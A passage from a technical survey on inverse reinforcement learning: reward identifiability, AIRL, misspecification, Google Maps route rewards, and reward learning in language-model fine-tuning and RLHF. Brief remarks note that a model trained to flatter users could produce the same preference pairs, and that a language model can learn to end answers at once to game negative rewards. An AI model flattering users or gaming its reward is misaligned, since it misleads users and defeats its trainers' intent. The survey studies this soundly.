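An analyst with only one policy has to pick a reward by convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares the conventions of economics and machine learning, and credits the underlying theorem to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. Economists often set the reward of one option to zero in every state. Applied to the study, this convention gives c = 0.41 and e = 0. Machine-learning researchers often assume the reward depends only on the state, which gives c = 0 and e = 0.45. The two conventions fit the records equally well but predict different behaviour at γ = 0.5.

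*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the reward is unique once the analyst fixes an "anchor", the average reward that a chosen reference policy would earn in each state. In the economists' convention, the reference policy always takes the same option. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead looks for a reward with few non-zero entries or a low-rank structure. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule and bounds the error of estimates from a limited record.

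These results give the estimator a definite target, but they do not show that the target is the expert's reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why more data cannot show this either. The policy depends only on differences in long-run value between actions in the same state, so raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount does not change the policy.

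The ambiguity is smaller when an expert makes a single choice with no later consequences. *IR$^3$* (2026) infers the reward behind a language model's answers by training a classifier to pick out the expert's answer from a set of baseline answers to the same prompt. This determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, so an analyst can compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, but not of answers to different prompts.

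### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the state-only assumption into AIRL, their adversarial method. Its discriminator has the form that Finn and colleagues used for whole trajectories, but it judges single steps:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(u | x)), with f = g(x) + γh(x′) − h(x),

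where π is the learner's current policy and D is the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The function g is the reward to keep. The function h absorbs shaping, and the designer discards it after training. If f could be any function of state and action, the best f would be the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is the cloning reward again.

When the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the ideal g is the true reward plus a constant, and the ideal h is the value function plus a constant. The dynamics must also satisfy a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability, which requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if the expert could reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

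To see why, suppose that two state-only rewards explain the same policy. They can differ only by Φ(x) − γE[Φ(x′)], which must not depend on the action. In a deterministic environment, all the states that the expert can reach from x in one step must therefore have the same potential. If links connect all the states, Φ is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

The condition fails for a machine that alternates between day states and night states. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 10 from that of every night state does not change the optimal behaviour, because the discounted 10 that follows cancels each 9. Cao and colleagues found that Fu's condition, on some readings, is not sufficient. If there is only one possible action and chance decides the next state, all the states can be linked, but the expert never makes a choice that could reveal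 anything about the reward. They proved that the condition is exactly right when the dynamics are deterministic, or when each state offers enough independent actions to control which of its possible successors comes next.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in three settings. In random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward. After they replaced the transition probabilities, the best policy for the recovered reward was also the best for the true reward. The policy for a reward that could depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

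In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze whose wall moved after training. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. The copied policy and the rewards that could depend on actions led the point along the old route, which the wall now blocked.

In the third test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. A policy copied by GAIL scored −58.8 and did not move forwards. An ant trained directly on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward was useful but gave less than half the achievable score.

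The state-only restriction lowered performance when the environment did not change. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on the action and 892 with a state-only one. A possible reason is that a state-only reward cannot penalise effort.

The same restriction rules out most linear-quadratic experts. Cao and colleagues' result for noisy scalar plants implies that, if the noise has a constant size, a state-only quadratic reward can explain an expert only if its average action cancels the whole expected deviation in one step. On the plant x′ = 2x + u, such an expert has a gain of 2. The expert considered earlier on that plant had a gain of 1.6, so its objective must depend on something besides the state, such as effort.

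### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classified demonstrations and other types of data by which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the present state and action, which adds an ambiguity they call redistribution. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 10 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5, so an expert who maximises average reward behaves the same way under either pair.

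| Data, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Long-run value of every action (the Q-function) | Redistribution |
| A soft-optimal policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Trajectories from a soft-optimal policy | The same, plus any change to rewards that no run can reach |
| An optimal policy, including all ties | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
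| Exact total reward of each complete run | Shaping with zero potential at every starting state; rewards that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of runs, with a known error model | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of pieces of runs | At least positive rescaling and rewards for impossible transitions; sometimes more |

An optimal policy is among the least informative sources about an objective. Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the error rate shows how much better one run is than another. If a judge who follows the assumed error model prefers one run 73 per cent of the time, that run's total reward is higher by 1, whereas a judge who always prefers it reveals only that it is better. Noisy comparisons lose this advantage if the error model is wrong.

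How much ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues show that most of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they do not show whether a chance of a large reward is worth the risk of a small one.

Changing the environment makes the problem much worse. Suppose an action gives a reward of 5 + z for one outcome and 5 − z for the other. If the outcomes are equally likely, the average reward is 5 for any z. If the first outcome's probability rises to 0.9, the average becomes 5 + 0.8z, which can be any number, depending on z. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual outcomes but preserves their original average, can give the new average rewards any values wherever the dynamics change. The proof requires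 rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution is no longer possible, though shaping still is.

They also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each source rules out some rewards that the other does not. In a fixed environment, most sources fail to rule out much the same rewards, so data from several environments are more promising.

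### When the decision rule is unknown

All these theorems assume that the analyst knows how the expert turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the policy p(R) and must infer both R and p from it.

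Without further assumptions, any reward is possible, since some planner turns it into the observed policy. The usual response in statistics is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and they argue that this preference favours absurd answers. Take the expert in the three-room example, who always walks right. Three explanations are:

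- the expert walks right whatever it wants, and wants nothing
- the expert values each move to the right for its own sake and never thinks ahead
- the expert dislikes each move to the right and always picks what it dislikes most.

Each absurd explanation needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest.

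Preferring simple explanations also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a skilled planner with reward R explains the behaviour, then so does an agent with reward −R that chooses whatever a skilled planner would choose for R. The two explanations are almost equally simple, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes very little code. The scalar expert, for example, might want deviation and effort but consistently choose actions that minimise them.

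Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable account would have to state the strength of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. This evidence makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest code.

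Watching the expert in more environments removes the ambiguity in Cao and colleagues' theorem, but it may not remove this one, because the planner is unknown in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational. They point out that people often agree about each other's goals, so they must already share some such assumptions.

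Both earlier and later work offers ways to supply them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote specific biases into the planner, such as short-sightedness and a discount rate that changes over time, and inferred preferences and biases together. Other researchers start with a noisily rational planner and let the data adjust it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gets the missing information from training cases in which the rewards are already known, so the learner can see how behaviour depends on reward. It still assumes that people pursue their own goals in the same way as they pursued the goals in the training cases.

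### How wrong can the assumed rule be?

No model of human decisions is exact, so Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the model a learner can tolerate. They studied the assumptions that the expert is optimal, soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Like a soft-optimal expert, a Boltzmann-rational one chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, but it calculates that value as if it would act perfectly from the next step on.

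| Learner assumes the expert is | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any random policy in which the best actions are the most likely | A wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong temperature, and some others that are hard to describe | A wrong temperature |
| Optimal | None | The ranking may be wrong even if the expert is optimal |

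The first row is encouraging because a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can misjudge the pattern of someone's mistakes and still work out the best policy, as long as the person takes the right action more often than any other. The inference fails when a bias makes a wrong action the most common one.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics if the learner has to consider every possible reward. Suppose an expert chooses between a prize worth 1 now and a prize worth 2 after ten steps, with γ = 0.9. The later prize is worth 0.70 at the time of the choice, so the expert takes the earlier one 58 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows the first prize's value but assumes γ = 0.99 would infer from these choices that the second is worth 0.77, less than the first, when the expert actually values it twice as much.

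Skalse and Abate's first analysis counted a learned reward as either right or wrong. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures how wrong it is. To compare two rewards, they remove shaping and redistribution from each, rescale each to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of zero means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed decision rule can cause very large errors in the learned reward.

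Restricting the possible rewards can help. For example, if the analyst knows that only one transition earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. As with the scalar expert's cost, the extra reliability comes from information that is not in the behaviour.

### Estimating false beliefs

Some apparent mistakes are sensible actions based on false beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) addresses experts who cannot see the full state. The method assumes that the expert acts rationally on its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The analyst searches for the beliefs and rewards that together best explain the actions.

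The scalar expert shows when this can work. As before, a gain of 3 at a = 1 fits either a correct belief with q/r = 3 or a belief that a is 0.5 with q/r = 6. Now suppose that the analyst also sees the expert at a = 4 and assumes that the expert underestimates a by the same amount δ on both plants. Each gain gives an equation:

q/r = k² − 2(a − δ)k.

With gains of 3 and 7.77, the solution is δ = 0.5 and q/r = 6. If the belief had been correct and q/r had been 3, the gain on the second plant would have been 8.36.

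This solution assumes that the cost has no product of state and action. An expert with correct beliefs and a cost of about 4.59x² + 1.59xu + u² would also use gains of 3 and 7.77. Cao and colleagues' method would return this second cost, because their theorem assumes that both experts know the dynamics. A third plant could in principle distinguish the two explanations, but at a = 2 they predict gains of 4.37 and 4.33, so the measurements would have to be accurate to about 1 per cent.

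*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead works out the range of actions an agent might take in changed conditions, given what is unknown about its model of the world. In this example, an engineer doesn't need to know whether the expert has a false belief or an unusual cost to predict the gain at a = 2, but a psychologist who wants to correct the false belief does need to know.

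## From 2013 to 2026: tests of whether recovering an objective beats copying

A learner that recovers a reward usually has something a clone lacks, such as a model of the dynamics, practice in the environment or extra data. If it outperforms the clone, any of these could be the reason, and few experiments control for them.

### Which rewards are worth estimating?

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked whether a learner should estimate a reward at all, since it must then solve a planning problem to get a policy. They first proved a discounted counterpart of the T²ε bound for a cloned policy, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T.

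Piot and colleagues compared the clone's bound with the bound for SCIRL, an inverse method that estimates a reward without repeated planning. SCIRL's bound contains a similar term, multiplied by a constant that may be large, and another term for errors in estimating the expert's feature expectations. They concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors. The comparison is loose, however, because the clone's bound holds for the expert's true reward, while SCIRL's holds for the reward that SCIRL returns.

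Their experiments, which gave a different answer, used 100 random Markov decision processes with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and 2 to 5 possible results for each action. Each learner saw one run of 50 to 500 steps by an optimal expert. The clone was a classifier that predicted the expert's action. SCIRL and a second inverse method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, each estimated a reward, which a planner then optimised. The score was how far each learner's policy fell short of the expert's in value, averaged over all starting states.

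In a second set of tests, they waited until after the demonstrations to change how likely each action's possible results were, without changing which results were possible. They also measured how well an exact copy of the expert's old policy would do under the new probabilities.

| Expert's reward | Original dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| A random value for every state-action pair | Cloning better as data increased | Cloning better |
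| Non-zero for at most one pair in 50 | Inverse methods better | Inverse methods beat even an exact copy, given enough data |
| A random value for every state, whatever the action | Inverse methods better, by more | Inverse methods beat even an exact copy, with less data |

When every state-action pair has its own reward, much of an action's value comes immediately, and a mistake still leads to a state that offers good rewards. The expert's choices depend little on the distant future, so the old policy remains nearly right when the dynamics change. An inverse method must also estimate hundreds of separate rewards from one run. If the reward instead depends only on the state, an action matters only through where it leads, and one mistake can greatly reduce the total reward.

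The planner used the exact transition probabilities, and the clone did not. The clone also stored a separate score for each state-action pair, so it had no basis for choosing an action in states the expert had not visited. A planner can choose sensibly there by working out how to reach rewarding states. On the original problems, the inverse methods' advantage may therefore come as much from using the dynamics as from recovering the reward. The tests with changed dynamics are better evidence for the reward, although the learner still needed the new transition probabilities. In those tests, more data from the original problem could at best make the clone an exact copy of the expert's behavior on that problem.

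Piot, Geist and Pietquin returned to the subject in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which shows that the two approaches can be defined so that each solution of one corresponds to exactly one solution of the other. A classifier often works by giving every action a score Q(x, u) and choosing the highest. Given the dynamics, those scores also define a reward:

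R(x, u) = Q(x, u) − γ E[ max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) ].

The classifier's choices are optimal under this reward by construction. IQ-Learn later used a version of the formula for soft-optimal policies.

If both methods search the same set of solutions, they differ in how they choose when several solutions fit the demonstrations. An imitation learner might prefer simple scores and an inverse learner simple rewards, and these preferences lead to different actions in states the expert never visited. In the 2017 experiments, algorithms based on the correspondence outperformed standard methods of both kinds.

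### Google Maps

The largest test of a recovered reward concerns route choice. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, using a road network with about 200 million states. They took the trips from two weeks of navigation records and used another 10 million for validation. The average car journey covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments.

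The reward starts from a hand-tuned cost, which is the predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A small neural network adjusts it using features such as distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Each link in the road network also has its own adjustment, with a penalty that keeps most of these adjustments at zero. Training raises the reward of links that travellers use more than the model predicts and lowers it for links they use less.

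To make those predictions, the algorithm assumes that a traveller chooses soft-optimally for the next H links and then follows the best path. It is equivalent to the maximum entropy method when H is unlimited, and to maximum margin planning without the margin when H = 0. With H = 10, the algorithm produced the best routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest of the route.

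Learning a reward has a practical advantage here because every trip may have a different destination. A table of actions would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ entries, one for each pair of current road segment and destination. The reward of a segment is the same for all destinations, so Google can calculate it once, store it and use a fast search to find the best route for each request. A neural network could replace the table by taking the destination as an input, but it would have to run at every step of every requested route.

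Planning also suits a changing road network, since the planner can remove a closed road and search again. The study did not test this because its training and validation trips came from the same two weeks. A new road would have no adjustment of its own until people had driven on it.

The measure was how often the best route under the reward matched the traveller's route exactly. Worldwide, the learned reward raised this from 42.8 per cent of car trips under the hand-tuned cost to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. For mopeds and scooters, the relative gain was about 24 per cent in nine metropolitan areas. Tests in those areas also show which parts of the reward helped:

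| Cost or reward | Car routes matched | Two-wheeler routes matched |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned, linear in road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned, separate adjustment for each link | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned, neural network and separate adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The separate adjustments made the largest difference, and some of them corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for that stretch to compensate. The adjustment improves directions, but it isn't evidence that drivers value that stretch in itself. Rewards learned in one metropolitan area were less accurate in others, so they were partly local.

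Barnes and colleagues found that a reward fitted to millions of trips predicts routes better than one that engineers tuned by hand, though much of that gain may come from having the trip data. They argue against cloning because of the computation needed to serve requests, but they did not train a clone to compare its accuracy.

### Fine-tuning a language model is cloning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to predict each token (a word or part of one) in a set of example answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics add that token to the text. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, and only the reward is missing.

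Practice is also easy to arrange for a language model, which can generate as many answers as its owner will pay for. No expert rates those answers, so an inverse method has to supply the reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses an approach similar to GAIL, training a reward model to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers.

The same review justifies this partly on the grounds that a clone's errors grow quadratically with the length of the task. That argument is weaker for language models because fine-tuning uses log loss and the same parameters at every token, which meets two of the conditions under which Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that a clone can avoid this growth. Another condition is that the model can represent the human experts exactly, which may not be true.

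### Comparing the two on the same text

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared cloning with GAIL and IQ-Learn. They rewrote IQ-Learn's objective as the cloning loss plus a penalty. For each token in a demonstration, the total is

−log π(u | x) + λ( V(x) + log π(u | x) − γV(x′) )².

The expression in brackets is the implied reward, which the penalty keeps small, as in the original IQ-Learn. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. They say this extends a link between cloning and inverse reinforcement learning made earlier in Piot, Geist and Pietquin's *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*.

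The extra term depends on the overall level of the scores that a language model gives to possible tokens. Cloning ignores this level because it uses only the probabilities computed from the scores, and adding 5 to every score leaves those unchanged. In IQ-Learn, the level sets V(x), the value of the text so far, and the penalty ties V(x) to the value after the next token. For example, suppose that γ = 1 and the demonstrated token has probability 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. If the value falls from 2 to 1.31, the implied reward is zero and there is no penalty. If it falls from 2 to 0, the implied reward is 1.31 and the penalty is about 1.7λ.

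This version of IQ-Learn, like cloning, learns from recorded text alone, so both methods can use the same examples. On English-to-German translation, with 285 million examples, cloning scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. IQ-Learn scored 34.6, with λ chosen on separate data. When Wulfmeier and colleagues mixed some of the model's own output into the training data, the score was still about 34.5.

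The most likely explanation for that gain is that the penalty regularises the model better. Practice and extra data can't explain it, and no one recovered a reward first and then optimised it. Cloning overfitted the translation data, and the researchers had to choose an earlier version of each model to limit the effect. On small samples from a news-summarisation task, cloning's performance fell as training continued, while IQ-Learn's did not. Adding an entropy bonus to cloning did not solve the problem.

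With T5 models, IQ-Learn performed only slightly better than cloning on summarisation and school mathematics. Its clearer advantage was that its answers varied more at a given level of performance. With a PaLM2 model, cloning still gave some of the best combinations of accuracy and variety at the lower end of the accuracy range. All these models were small by 2026 standards, and the largest T5 had about 3 billion parameters.

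Learning from their own output helped language models less than it helps robots. On mathematics problems, it made the smallest T5 model's answers more varied but barely more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can't undo a mistake, since a wrong word stays in the text. They illustrated the idea with a simple task in which one action in ten goes wrong. Learning from its own attempts raised the learner's success rate by more than 11 per cent when it could return to the path after a mistake. When it could not return, the difference was within the margin of error.

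GAIL was harder to use. It had to start from a cloned model, and the researchers found it very difficult to stabilise on PaLM2. A language model can end its answer at any point, so if the discriminator gives negative rewards, the model can learn to stop immediately. With positive rewards, it often wrote until it reached the length limit. Adding the cloning loss helped to prevent this.

Cloning is also faster. On the largest T5 model, one update took 1.03 seconds with cloning and 1.36 seconds with IQ-Learn. Generating a batch of practice answers added 1.82 seconds.

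The researchers also tested whether the extracted rewards were informative by comparing each generated answer's total reward with its score on the task. The rank correlation was 0.64 for one summarisation measure, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics, where only the final number counts. Rewards calculated the same way from a clone had correlations close to zero, but the clone is a weak comparison because cloning never trains the score levels used in the calculation. The extracted rewards gave consistent results only when training included some of the model's own answers, although the translation scores had not needed them.

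### Rewards from demonstrations alone

If fine-tuning is cloning, any fine-tuned model already provides the log-policy reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that fine-tuning is equivalent to a reduced form of IQ-Learn, without discounting. It then uses the implied reward, measured against a baseline, to train the model further by reinforcement learning. This second stage uses the same demonstrations as the first. The paper tests the method on four language models and four instruction-following benchmarks.

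That second stage has no new information about the expert, so if it helps, the reason must be the model's practice on its own answers, the choice of baseline, or the way the new training objective uses the old information. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) focuses on practice. It describes fine-tuning as learning only from someone else's answers, and asks whether a model that also learns from its own can match reinforcement learning when demonstrations are the only data.

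Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead restrict the reward to a small set of features that describe each answer. Their method, PARED, uses these features to train a simple discriminator to separate the demonstrations from the model's own answers, which produces an explicit reward that people can inspect. As in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments, the reward can represent only preferences that the chosen features capture.

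They report improvements from two uses of this reward, both with and without earlier fine-tuning. One is further training by reinforcement learning, which combines the effect of the reward with that of practice. The other is reranking, in which the model writes several answers and the one with the highest reward is used. Reranking leaves the policy unchanged, so it isolates the effect of the reward better, although it takes extra computation for every answer. Wiliński and colleagues also trained a single model to adapt its answers to the preferences of different audiences.

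### Rewards from human comparisons

Most reward models for language models come from another kind of data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual formula makes the probability of preferring answer A equal to

exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ).

The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. It expresses the difference in reward between two answers in terms of the probabilities the language model gives them, so it can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

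Sun and van der Schaar count both methods as inverse reinforcement learning because both infer an objective from human feedback. Wulfmeier and colleagues keep the terms apart, since inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations and the learner's own behaviour, not pairs that people have judged. The distinction matters because models trained on comparisons often outperform models that are only fine-tuned, but have also had more information from people. *Self-Rewarding PPO* attributes part of their better generalisation to this extra information. Such results therefore don't show that recovering a reward from demonstrations would beat cloning them.

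Comparisons are useful because, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, many people can choose the better of two answers but would find it difficult or expensive to write a good one. A learner can also use comparisons to do better than any demonstrator. The review reports that training a separate reward model on comparisons can outperform direct preference optimisation after careful tuning, but that the direct method is more stable and needs less tuning.

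The review's other main example is mathematical reasoning, where reinforcement learning has led to longer chains of reasoning and self-correction that imitation rarely produces. Systems such as DeepSeek-R1 can use a rule that checks the final answer as the reward. Because that reward comes from the task, their success supports reinforcement learning but provides little evidence about the inverse problem.

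### Recovering the reward of a trained model

A language model trained by reinforcement learning can serve as the expert. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, on a known reward: a classifier's judgement of how toxic a text was. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs.

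Their inverse method is based on maximum margin planning. Each training pair has a non-toxic output from the trained model and a toxic output from the model before that training. The method fits a reward, linear in the base model's internal representation of the text, that scores the non-toxic output higher by a margin. The penalty is larger when the toxic output scores higher.

The recovered rewards correctly classified 84.2 per cent of 500 labelled sentences, half of them toxic, for the smaller model and 88.5 per cent for the larger. The test used labels for single sentences rather than people's choices between two answers, although the paper's abstract describes the result as accuracy in predicting human preferences. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50 per cent, the level of guessing. The method could therefore help an auditor detect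 whether training for a known goal had worked.

It is less able to discover an unknown goal, because the analyst has already marked the non-toxic output as preferred in every pair. A model trained both to avoid toxicity and to flatter its users could produce the same pairs. A high score also does not mean that the recovered reward equals the original. Both recovered rewards classified the sentences slightly better than the original did, whereas an exact copy would have scored the same.

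Accuracy also doesn't measure how a reward ranks texts within each class. Suppose one reward gives 3 to a helpful answer, 1 to an evasive one and −1 to a toxic one, while another gives 1, 3 and −1. Both separate toxic from non-toxic answers perfectly, but optimising the first produces helpful answers and optimising the second produces evasive ones. Joselowitz and colleagues found a milder form of this ambiguity among 60 rewards saved during one training run. Eight classified similarly well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They see this variety as useful because a practitioner can choose among the rewards, but the practitioner, not the model's behaviour, then determines which reward is used.

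Training a new model on the recovered reward is a stronger test, because the model can exploit errors in the reward that a fixed set of sentences would not reveal. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts. The ± values are the spread over 15 repetitions.

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.4% | 23.7% |
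| Reinforcement learning, true reward | 6.7 ± 0.4% | 22.2 ± 1.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, recovered reward | 6.2 ± 1.0% | 22.3 ± 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward recovered from a badly trained model | 16.5 ± 3.2% | 23.6 ± 0.5% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the true one. The larger model is a less useful test, since even the true reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points. Both new models also learned from text they generated during training. Joselowitz and colleagues did not try the simplest alternative, fine-tuning the original model directly on the trained model's non-toxic outputs. Without that comparison, the results don't show whether the recovered reward achieved anything that cloning could not.
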